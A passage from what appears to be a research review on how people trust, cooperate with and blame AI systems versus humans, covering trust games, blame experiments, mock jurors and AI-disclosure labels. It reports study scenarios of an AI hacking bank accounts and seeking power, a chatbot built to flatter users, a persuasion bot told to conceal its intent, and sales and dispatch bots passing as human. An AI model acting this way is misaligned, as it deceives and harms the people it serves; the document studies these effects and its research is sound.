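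*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) also found that chatting affects cooperation more than the partner's label does. Its 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2, and knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. A single chat before the game raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%, and when chat was available, participants cooperated with the AI no less than with a human. But they tended to reciprocate a human partner's moves, while they cooperated with the AI unconditionally. This trust may have been well calibrated, because GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. If a player cooperates unconditionally because she mistakes a human for such an AI, the human can exploit her.

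In groups, the label can have almost no effect. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed 236 participants in groups of three people and a program. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four players. Each token in the pot therefore returned 1.5 tokens to the group, but only 0.375 to the player who gave it.

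Some groups read that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Participants based their contributions mainly on what the group and they themselves had given in the previous round. The equivalence test ruled out a label effect as large as 5 tokens in either direction. Nearly a fifth of participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the result.

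Labels may still matter to a customer. Participants saw only the group's total, and the program's strategy made little difference either, though it gave everything in some groups, nothing in others, and matched the average in the rest. If people respond in much the same way to a generous player as to a free-rider, we can't expect them to respond to that player's label. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can see who gave what, whereas the customer sees every word that Sam writes.

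### Closeness to a mislabelled partner

People can also warm to a conversation partner because of what the partner reveals about themselves. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to set questions with a partner. The deeper questions were about topics such as their most treasured memory. Half of the partners' answers came from real students and half from characters invented by Google's PaLM 2. The partners' answers were all written beforehand, so none responded to what a participant wrote.

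Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from less to more overlap. When everyone believed the partner was human, participants who exchanged deep answers felt closer to the AI characters (4.48) than to the students (3.85), probably because the AI characters disclosed more about themselves.

A second study, limited to the deeper questions, independently varied whether the partner was really a human or an AI and which of the two participants were told it was. Averaged over real humans and AIs, participants felt closer to a supposed human (4.17) than to a supposed AI (3.72), and their replies to the supposed AI were about 8% shorter. According to the paper's full title, the AI did better only when people thought it was human. The evidence for this is weaker than for the label effect, because the test of whether the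 label changed the AI's advantage was not statistically significant.

These results don't directly show good or bad calibration, since closeness has no correct level. But people who felt close to an AI character labelled as human were responding to invented memories, and a romance scammer could exploit that closeness to ask for money. Kleinert and colleagues included a trust game with real money but dropped it from the analysis because almost half of participants sent the maximum. They also excluded six participants who doubted that the exchange was live, so the results describe people who believed the label and leave out some who were unsure.

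### Messages that AI may have written

Zhu and Molnar tested their formula in a more common situation, an email from a real person who may have used AI. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to rate the sender. One group read that the sender had written the email, a second that AI had generated it, and a third that they couldn't know which. A fourth group read nothing about AI.

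Participants rated the sender much less favourably when they knew that AI had generated the email. Those who read nothing about AI rated the sender almost the same as those who knew that a person had written it. Even participants who had been reminded that AI might have written the email formed impressions that Zhu and Molnar consider too positive. Yet 46% of participants said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

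The size of this mistake depends on the share of emails that AI generates. The 46% is the share of people who used AI at least once, not the share of their messages. Suppose people rate a sender 80 out of 100 when they know she wrote the email and 50 when they know AI did. If AI generates 10% of emails, the formula gives 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77, so readers who treat every email as human rate the sender only 3 points too high. If AI generates 46%, the formula gives about 66, and they rate her about 14 points too high. These ratings also concern the sender, and an email can be true or false whether a person or AI wrote it.

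This matches the main result of Dvorak and colleagues. In both experiments, people who didn't know whether they were dealing with AI responded much as they would to a human, although one experiment measured impressions and the other measured decisions about money.

People who do become suspicious often suspect the wrong person. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) paired 438 people to discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. The app offered some of them, at random, "smart replies", short AI-written responses that can be sent with one tap. Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used them. Their guesses correlated with actual use at only 0.22, so actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in suspicion.

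The more participants suspected a partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative they rated that partner and the less warmth they felt. Actual use improved both ratings, probably because smart replies tend to be cheerful. People could therefore gain goodwill by using AI unnoticed, or lose it by being wrongly suspected of using it.

The evidence that actual use is beneficial is stronger than the evidence about suspicion, because it rests on random assignment. Suspicion may be a result of dislike as well as a cause of it. A participant who found her partner cold may have decided afterwards that the replies were automatic. If suspicion does lower trust, it can do little to help people calibrate their trust, because it is only weakly related to actual use.

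### Recognising an AI teammate

Longer contact gives people more evidence about whether a partner is human. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired 2,234 Americans with either another participant or an AI agent to write advertisements for 40 minutes. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could chat, edit text and choose images. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was a person or an AI until a survey at the end.

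Of the participants with an AI partner, 94.5% recognised it, but only 57.4% of those with a human partner recognised the human, and the other 42.6% counted as false alarms. On the measures used for imitation tests, this gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about −0.7, so participants could tell the difference fairly well but leaned strongly towards "AI". Some of this lean comes from the scoring. Participants rated their agreement with "I believe my partner was an AI during the task" on a seven-point scale, and Ju and Aral counted the neutral midpoint as "AI". Undecided participants were therefore scored as correct if their partner was an AI and as wrong if their partner was human.

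After 40 minutes of chat and a direct question, many people no longer assumed that their partner was human. The players in Dvorak's games treated unknown partners as human, but they had no conversation to judge by, and nobody asked them what their own partner was. A customer who exchanges a few lines with Sam is probably closer to those players.

Recognition may also have helped people work with the AI. Participants who recognised an AI partner sent more messages, and a larger share of these were about the task. In teams with an AI, people who wrote more about the task produced better advertisements, while those who tried harder to be sociable produced worse ones. In teams of two humans, sociable messages were associated with higher output. Someone who mistakes an AI for a person may spend time building rapport that doesn't improve the work.

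Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that knowing what a partner is improves calibration, because people can use the knowledge to decide what to delegate. On average, teams with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per person than human teams, with better text and worse images. Participants with an AI partner left 58% of the text to it, compared with 50% in human pairs. Those who delegated more got better text but no better images, which fits the agent's strengths.

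But Ju and Aral randomly assigned partners, not whether participants recognised them. Attentive participants may have been more likely both to notice the AI and to write good advertisements. Only about one in eighteen participants with an AI partner failed to recognise it, so the comparison group is small. To find out whether recognition itself helps, researchers would have to tell a random half of the participants what their partner is and compare their work with the other half's.

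## Blame experiments with people, machines and firms

The trust experiments don't cover what happens when a customer like the one in the coat example learns that the limit was thirty days. Psychologists have studied how people decide that someone is to blame for a bad outcome, and have compared the blame people assign to employees, machines and firms.

### The questions that lead to blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose what they call the path model. According to the model, people reach a judgement of blame by answering a series of questions:

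1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent (a person or a group) cause it?
3. Did the agent cause it intentionally?
4. If so, did the agent have reasons that justify it?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

If no agent caused the event, the search for someone to blame ends there, though people may still be angry or sad, as they are about bad weather. People blame someone who causes harm by accident only if that person was obliged to prevent it and able to do so. To be blamed, an agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people don't blame infants.

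People don't always work through the questions one at a time. Someone who hears about a school shooting, for example, can answer several at once. When people know little, Malle and colleagues expect them to ask first about the agent, then about intention, then about reasons. That is a problem for the customer, because several of her answers depend on whether Sam is a human or a bot.

| Question | If Sam is an employee | If Sam is a bot |
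|---|---|---|
| Can Sam understand and follow norms? | Yes | Philosophers disagree |
| Did Sam mislead her on purpose? | Possibly, to end the chat | Philosophers disagree about whether it can |
| Should Sam have got the deadline right? | Yes, it is part of the job | The duty seems to belong to the shop |
| Could Sam have got it right? | Usually, by looking it up | It depends partly on the documents the shop loaded |

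She can answer more of these questions about the shop. It had Sam answer her, it should have made sure Sam's answers were right, and it could probably have done so by training an employee or testing a bot. She can also answer them about herself, because she knows she could have looked up the policy. If people need answers before they can blame someone, not knowing whether Sam is a human or a bot should shift blame from Sam towards the shop and the customer. Malle and colleagues did not make this prediction, and a well-known bias works against the shift towards the customer. *Users taking the blame?* notes that people tend to credit themselves for successes and blame others, including machines, for failures.

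### Failures by chatbots and employees

Marketing researchers have tested a simpler case, in which customers know whether a person or a robot served them. Belanche, Casaló and colleagues (2020), in *Robots or frontline employees?*, asked Americans to imagine a human or robot hotel receptionist or restaurant waiter. Respondents held the robot less responsible than the employee for how the service went, and held the firm more responsible when it used a robot. Both differences were larger after bad service than after good.

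Respondents also expected an employee to do better next time, but a robot to improve little. This is often reasonable for a shop's bot, since a bot that reads an old returns page will give the same wrong answer until somebody replaces the page. A customer who mistakes the bot for a careless employee may wrongly expect the next person she asks to get it right.

Chatbots seem to have a similar effect. In an experiment from *Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden, 2023), people saw a chatbot as lacking intentions and control, so they didn't hold it responsible and put more of the responsibility on the company. *The blame shift* (Ryoo, Jeon and Kim, 2024) also reports that robot failures make people hold service firms more accountable.

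Pavone and colleagues suggest that human-like visual features might reduce blame on the company, as Danaher feared. If so, a shop benefits in two ways from a bot that passes for a person, because customers trust the bot more beforehand and blame the shop less afterwards.

The shift of blame to the firm doesn't always appear. In three experiments, Huang (2021) compared failures by an AI recommendation system with failures by an employee and found no difference in how much people blamed the firm. But people were less willing to complain about the firm to others when the AI had failed. A recommendation system doesn't converse as Sam does, which may explain part of the difference from the chatbot results.

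*To err is human* (2021) reports four experiments in which customers were angrier about the mistakes of self-service machines than about those of employees. Empathy reduced their anger at employees but not at machines. Anger isn't blame as Malle and colleagues define it, and people can be furious with a machine without thinking that it did wrong. But the results suggest that employees whom customers mistake for bots may get the anger that people direct at machines, without the sympathy that people extend to one another.

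### A scapegoat in the messaging app

A customer may also know that a person is involved but not which words came from software. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, tested a mild form of this uncertainty with 113 students. Each student chatted with a partner for five minutes, and the two then had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get lifeboat places. The partner worked for the researchers and followed a script, either agreeing with the student or refusing to.

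Some students used WhatsApp, while others used Google Allo, which offered them AI-written smart replies. Afterwards, they divided responsibility for the outcome so that the shares added up to 100%. The table shows the average shares when the conversation failed.

| Responsible for the failure | WhatsApp | Allo, with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| The partner | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| The student | 16.5% | 20.1% |
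| The AI | Not an option | About 16% |

The AI's share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares. A few students gave the AI a very large share, so Hohenstein and Jung prefer an average that excludes extreme values, which puts the AI's share at 7.5%. When the conversation succeeded, the AI's share was too small to distinguish from zero.

The assistant sent none of the AI's suggestions, so students who thought the app had made their partner difficult were blaming it for messages a person had chosen from a script. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure.

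Part of the effect may come from the questionnaire, which gave students who used WhatsApp two parties to blame and those who used Allo three. Almost any third option will attract some blame. But the extra option can't easily explain why students also rated the uncooperative partner as more trustworthy on Allo (3.04, against 1.92 on WhatsApp). The size of the effect is uncertain because the two groups used different apps and only 24 students in each had a failed conversation that counted.

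The result suggests that customers of a hybrid service may partly blame an employee's mistake on software that had no role in it. That would mislead a shop that used complaints to decide whether to fix the bot or retrain the staff.

### Jurors who can't blame the AI

People sometimes blame an AI system even though it can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that blame when people can't assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories about an accidental loss of $100,000. In each story, a victim sued the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

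The jurors first learned a simplified legal test of fault. A party was at fault if it had acted without reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if such harm was foreseeable. They then worked through three phases:

- In phase 1, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system.
- In phase 2, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three.
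- In phase 3, they learned how their percentages would affect who paid, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed the sums.

In phase 1, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story, and 25% of all individual verdicts did so. The jurors who faulted the AI were only slightly more likely than the others, if at all, to think that the AI systems they used could plan, control themselves or feel. Some treated the AI as somewhat independent, while others blamed it a little but said that the deployer should have taught it better.

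One juror's answers show where the AI's share could go in phase 2. The middle rows give two standards Nguyen and colleagues used for comparison.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Phase 2 answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

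This juror moved the AI's 15% to the victim and the user and also took another 10% from the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of fault from the AI to the victim or the user "blame leakage". It occurred in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%) by the standard in which the deployer takes everything, and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the proportional standard.

Which figure to use depends on what we think a deployer owes. If a bot is like an employee, whose share of fault the law usually adds to the employer's, then any of the bot's share that jurors shift to the victim should have gone to the company, and 73% is the right figure. But that figure includes jurors who merely scaled up the remaining shares, without deciding to protect the company. The 27% is better evidence that some people single out the victim or the user for blame once they can't blame the machine.

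Even the 27% may be too high. Every juror went from phase 1 to phase 2, and no comparison group answered the first question twice, so some of the changes could be second thoughts that jurors would have had anyway. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this problem by reminding jurors of their earlier answers.

The customer in the coat example is both the user and the victim, because she typed the question and lost the $100. Any blame that shifts to either role would therefore fall on her. However, she did much less to cause the harm than most of the users in the study, and none of the study's victims had been talking to the AI.

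Money had little influence on the verdicts. In phase 3, some jurors learned a rule that makes the payout jump when a party's fault crosses a threshold, such as a rule that pays nothing to a victim who is at all at fault. Of their 258 verdicts, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned rules without one. A combined analysis found a shift of about four percentage points in the victim's favour. The jurors whose verdicts crossed the threshold seldom mentioned the money. One lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which was just enough for him to be paid, and called it a small adjustment.

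The study also tested the path model. Jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When these answers ranked one party above another, jurors gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with an expected 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares of fault differed by ten points or less only 37% of the time. The model therefore predicts fairly well which party gets more blame, but it is poor at predicting how much each gets.

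### The husband who didn't call back

In one of the stories, a fan of a TikTok influencer made fake recordings of her crying that she had been kidnapped, and shared them on a forum. He made one with a general-purpose AI system and the others with older voice-cloning software that didn't use AI. An anonymous scammer played one to her husband, who panicked and sent $100,000 without calling her. The police never found the scammer and couldn't tell which recording he had used.

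Nguyen and colleagues told jurors that the couple had no obligation to be more careful than other people, but that the husband could have called his wife, whose phone was on all day. On a strict reading of the path model, someone who had the capacity to prevent harm but no obligation to do so shouldn't be blamed. The researchers nevertheless wrote the story to imply about 20% fault for the couple and 80% for the fan, and the average verdicts in phase 2 came close to that.

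The average seems to obscure a disagreement about whether failing to verify a familiar voice is a fault at all. In the group for which the study reports the spread, only 7 of 44 verdicts (16%) assigned the couple between 1% and 20% of the fault. The rest assigned them either none or more than 20%, so many of the people who did see a fault apparently considered it serious.

Jurors couldn't assign any fault to the scammer who stole the money, because he wasn't a party to the lawsuit. They divided the fault only among the others, and might have given the couple a far smaller share if they could have blamed him too. They had also just been taught a test for carelessness, which encouraged them to look for it.

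The AI system received some fault in 15.6% of the verdicts, even though nobody knew whether it had made the recording. The figure was 37% to 40% in the two stories in which the AI had clearly contributed, by leaking a manuscript or deleting business data. Uncertainty about the AI's role may have reduced the blame it received, but the stories differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this. In another group, 44 of 52 verdicts (85%) gave no fault in phase 2 to the deployer, the company behind the AI. The study doesn't report blame leakage for this story separately.

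The husband's mistake looks more obvious to a juror than it did to him. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) note in *Who is responsible?* that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, which can lead them to blame the victim. The jurors knew from the first line that the voice was fake, but people who hear a good voice clone usually think it is the real speaker.

People who watch someone argue with a misbehaving AI can be just as strict. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants often faulted the human for not understanding the AI's limits. Some asked why the person hadn't shut it down or switched to another model, and experienced users frequently blamed poor prompting. Others blamed the programmer. A customer who thinks Sam is an employee can't follow any of this advice, because people don't reword questions for a shop assistant as they would for a language model.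 Yet anyone who later learns that Sam was a bot may judge the customer as if she had known.

### Who chose the harmful act

How much blame an AI receives also depends on how much it decided for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave 50 people a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the AI does it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 and the user 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the loss and better able to foresee it.

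A second experiment varied how much the AI decided. When the user ordered the hacking, a case of misuse, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the AI chose the means itself, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. They were almost the same, 49 and 73, when the AI also decided on its own to seek power and hacked the banks to pay for it. Participants seem to have cared much more about who chose the criminal act than about who chose the goal behind it.

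Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out. The table compares the blame for each role across the two experiments.

| Role in the story | Blame if an AI has the role | Blame if a person has it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the banks on someone's orders | 47 | 87 |
| Chooses to hack the banks | 74 | 94 |
| Orders the hacking | 57 | 87 |
| Asks only for money | 26 | 50 |

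In every role, the person received 20 to 40 points more than the AI. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the two sets of participants separately, and the swap also changed whether the other party was a person or an AI. Participants may see an AI that obeys a person as a tool but think that a person who obeys an AI could have refused.

These results also explain why studies can disagree about whether people blame machines more. In the first story, the AI got more blame than the user. But a person who chose to hack the banks got more blame than an AI that made the same choice. Whether the machine gets more blame depends on whether we compare two parties to one event or a person and a machine in the same role.

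Research on driving shows a similar disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Awad and colleagues in which a human and an automated system drove as a team and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the automated system less than the human. But Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested. The studies covered different situations and kinds of error, so neither result supports a general rule about blaming machines.

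In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found further evidence that people judge robots and humans differently in moral dilemmas, and blame robots more when they fail to act. Stedtler and Leventi summarise work by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human if they thought it was autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings if they thought it wasn't.

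A customer might ask whether Sam deserves more blame than the shop, or whether Sam would deserve more blame as a person than as a bot. These are separate questions, and not knowing what Sam is directly affects the second. If the difference in the table carried over to service mistakes, mistaking a bot for an employee could add 20 points or more to Sam's blame for the same words. But the difference could be much smaller, because giving a wrong deadline is an accident, not a crime like hacking a bank.

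The shop's share of the blame may depend on how many other parties the customer hears about. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI much as before. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

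The shop resembles that user, since it gave the bot a harmless goal and the bot produced the harm. It might therefore escape some blame by truthfully telling the customer about its software supplier and the model's developer, even if the shop had made the decisive mistake. Blame is a separate question from payment, however. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

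### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these experiments asks people to blame a wrongdoer who might be a human or an AI system, and apparently no published experiment does. A few come close. Hohenstein and Jung's students didn't know whether AI had written their partner's messages, but they knew the partner was a person. In the kidnapping story, the tool was unknown and the scammer was missing, but jurors couldn't blame the scammer. In *Who Is to Blame?*, people can't tell whether they or their partner caused a joint failure, but they know the partner is a virtual agent.

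The coat example could become the missing experiment. Participants would chat with "Sam", receive a wrong deadline and lose part of their payment because of it. The wrong answer would be worded identically for everyone. The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. They would tell the first group that Sam was an employee, the second that Sam was a bot, the third that there was a 40% chance Sam was a bot, and the fourth nothing about what Sam was.

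Participants would then rate the blame that Sam, the shop, the developer and they themselves deserved, each on its own scale. They would also answer the path model's questions about each party, which would show where they got stuck. Zhu and Molnar's formula for impressions gives a benchmark for blame too. Suppose that Sam receives 70 points as a known employee and 30 as a known bot. Someone who gives each possibility its proper weight would assign

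0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54

An average near 70 in the third group would mean that people assume Sam is human and blame accordingly. An average well below 30 would suggest that they withhold blame from someone they can't identify. The other ratings would then show whether participants blamed the shop or themselves more instead. If ratings vary about as much as Carro and Lagnado's did, with a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, about 55 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 54 and 70. A five-point rise in blame towards the customer would probably go unnoticed with groups of that size, and detecting it reliably would take more than 500 people per group.

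In a second stage, the researchers would tell the uncertain participants what Sam was and ask them to rate everyone again. They would choose at random whether to say "employee" or "bot", and would explain the deception at the end. If blame moved to the levels in the groups that knew from the start, uncertainty would only have delayed an accurate judgement. If participants who had first blamed a careless employee kept blaming Sam, or themselves, after learning that Sam was a bot, then telling customers about the bot after a complaint would be too late to correct the blame.

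## Experiments that tell people they are dealing with AI

The shop could end the customer's uncertainty by putting "Sam is an AI assistant" above the chat window. Researchers have tried such notices in sales calls, political chats and personal advice. We can apply two tests to their results. The behaviour test asks whether people acted differently once they knew, and the calibration test asks whether they came closer to relying on the bot as much as its quality justified.

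A notice that passes the behaviour test can still fail the calibration test. In the first version of the coat example, a customer who takes the bot for a person relies on it at 0.90, although its true reliability is 0.60. A notice that lowers her reliance to 0.60 passes both tests. But if the word "bot" puts her off so much that her reliance drops to 0.20, the notice changes her behaviour more and fails the calibration test, because she now under-trusts the bot by 0.40, where before she over-trusted it by 0.30.

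### Sales calls that open with a notice

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), an early field experiment, reports the largest drop. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive a highly structured sales call from a bot or a human worker. Bots that didn't disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

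The notice clearly changed customers' behaviour. Those who heard it were curt and their calls were shorter, and hang-ups alone don't explain the lost sales. They also rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Its competence hadn't changed, so Luo and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to a prejudice against machines. If they are right, customers who learned they were talking to a bot trusted it less than its competence warranted.

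However, they measured the bot's competence at selling, and a sale can leave the buyer worse off. Suppose that 100 people would buy from the unlabelled bot, and that each buyer the product suits gains $100 while each of the others loses $300. If it suits 90 of them, the buyers gain $6,000 in total. If it suits 60, they lose $6,000. A notice that puts off four fifths of both the suited and the unsuited buyers cuts sales equally in either case, but it costs buyers $4,800 in the first and saves them $4,800 in the second. The customers probably did underrate what the bot knew, but we can't tell from sales whether they were wrong not to buy.

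Customers may also refuse to deal with a bot for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a publisher's summary of the experiment, points out that an extra bot call costs a company almost nothing. A customer may reasonably decline to spend ten minutes on such a call, or may want a seller she can reproach later. Someone who hangs up for these reasons isn't misjudging the bot's reliability. A company that hides the bot because customers would refuse it is overriding a choice that was theirs to make.

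### Truck drivers and a bot that says "uh"

A later trial found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform whose bot phones truck drivers to offer them loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. Some versions opened with a notice that the caller was a bot, and some added interjections ("well", "mm-hmm") or filler words ("that, uh"). The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with a plain call without a notice, from the paper's online appendix.

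| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in taking the load |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | −11.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Notice, interjections and filler words | +1.8 (could be chance) | +15.0 |

Using both kinds of humanlike speech made up for the responses lost to the notice, bringing the response rate back to about that of the plain call. But among calls with both kinds of humanlike speech, adding the notice still lowered the response rate by 5.5 points (from 7.3 points above the plain call to 1.8 above), about half the drop it caused in the plain call. The notice had no visible effect on interest in the load, with or without humanlike speech, so the drivers it put off may mostly have been people who would have turned the load down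 anyway.

Whether the "uhs" undo the notice depends on what drivers believed by the end of the call. In a sample recording, the bot hesitates, says hello and introduces itself with a Chinese phrase that literally means "intelligent customer service". In its next turn it says, "I am the dispatcher." A driver who misses the first phrase would hear what sounds like a slightly flustered human dispatcher. Drivers may have known they were talking to a bot and found this one more pleasant, in which case the notice worked, or they may have forgotten or doubted the notice, in which case the speech cancelled it. Response rates would look the same in both cases, but asking drivers afterwards whether a person or a bot had called would show which was true.

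Xu and colleagues think that humanlike speech works by raising trust, and found that drivers revealed more information to the bot when it spoke this way. By the calibration test, this is an improvement only if drivers had trusted the bot too little, because the bot had no more information about the load when it said "uh". The extra trust probably did drivers little harm, since the loads were real. But a scammer can add the same hesitations, and listeners to scam calls took them as signs that the caller was human.

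YunYou has adopted the humanlike features. Among 572 drivers whom the bot called both before and after the change, the response rate rose by 6.8 points and interest by 12.4. There was no comparison group, so other changes on the platform may have caused part of the rise.

### Why one notice cost so much more than the other

The two headline figures, 79.7% and 11%, measure different things. The 79.7% is a relative fall in purchases. The 11% is a fall in percentage points in the share of drivers who responded at all, from roughly 85%, which is about 13% in relative terms. The notice had no detectable effect on drivers' interest in the load, the freight trial's closest measure to a purchase, so the contrast between the two results is even wider than the headline figures suggest.

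The task probably explains a lot of it. YunYou's bot reads out a route and asks whether the truck is empty, and someone else discusses the price later. A driver can say yes without trusting the caller much, and the answer doesn't commit them to anything. Someone who buys a financial product over the phone relies on the seller's explanation when spending money, so doubts about the seller's knowledge matter much more.

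Familiarity with AI may also matter. In the sales experiment, customers with prior experience of AI reacted less strongly to the notice, and the freight platform's drivers may have been used to automated calls. But the trials also differ in their customers, products, wording and years, so we can't be confident in any single explanation. Both used tightly scripted bots, so their results are a poor guide to how people would treat a current bot that can respond to whatever they ask.

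Timing doesn't explain the gap, since both notices came at the start of the call. Within the sales experiment, though, a later notice reduced sales less. This may be because a customer who has listened for a few minutes can judge the bot by how it performs and relies less on her idea of what bots are like, in which case her trust may be better calibrated. Or she may have already put time into the call and half made up her mind, so that refusing after the notice is uncomfortable. In either case, the company loses fewer sales by delaying the notice.

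### Labels that leave people unmoved

In several more recent experiments, labels have had almost no effect. Zhu and Molnar's formula for impressions helps to explain how this can happen. A truthful notice moves someone from I_U, the weighted average for an unidentified sender, to I_AI, the impression of a known AI, so the effect of the notice is

I_AI − I_U = p_H × (I_AI − I_H)

A notice therefore has little effect if people already think they are dealing with AI (p_H, the probability they assign to dealing with a human, is near zero) or if they would respond to a person and an AI in much the same way (I_AI is close to I_H).

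Telling people that a chatbot is AI should have little effect if they already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a permanent banner both stated that AI was involved. The study was large enough to rule out a labeling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it. But 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered one. Because almost everyone knew (p_H = 0.02), even a 50-point difference between responses to a person and to an AI would produce a labeling effect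 of only 1 point.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written argument for a policy. They were told that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. The labels could change what people believed about the author, because among those who read no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Nearly everyone believed the labels, yet support for the policy rose by about the same amount in all three groups (9.74 points on average). It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings of the message's accuracy didn't differ significantly either.

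Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a factual, well-argued message is convincing whoever wrote it, and that an AI label might weaken a more personal message more. Other experiments have found that the label reduces persuasion. In one, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than the same arguments attributed to a human, especially an expert.

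By the calibration test, a label that has no effect may not be a failure. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages before anyone read them, so ignoring the label didn't make readers less accurate. A German experiment also used correct information. In it, 508 adults read a chatbot's advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and half of them also saw a disclaimer that the bot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the bot or how credible they found the advice, but a fall in trust would have made their judgement worse. Also, 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had read about the bot's sources, although excluding these participants didn't change the result. To find out whether labels protect people, researchers have to test them on answers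 that are wrong or biased.

### Warnings about what the bot will do

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used biased answers in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a bot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." Two more groups read that the bot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one of these also read that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

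The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The warnings about flattery slightly lowered trust in the bot and ratings of its objectivity, but people who read them were still about as sure they had been in the right and about as unwilling to make amends. This fits well with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, since the warnings changed people's attitude but had no detectable effect on their behaviour. The results don't exclude a modest drop in how right people felt, so the warnings may have had a small benefit. But none of the three labels clearly passed the calibration test on this advice, which deserved less reliance.

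A more specific notice did change behaviour in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A third group saw the AI label and the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, half as much as in the other groups. They argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

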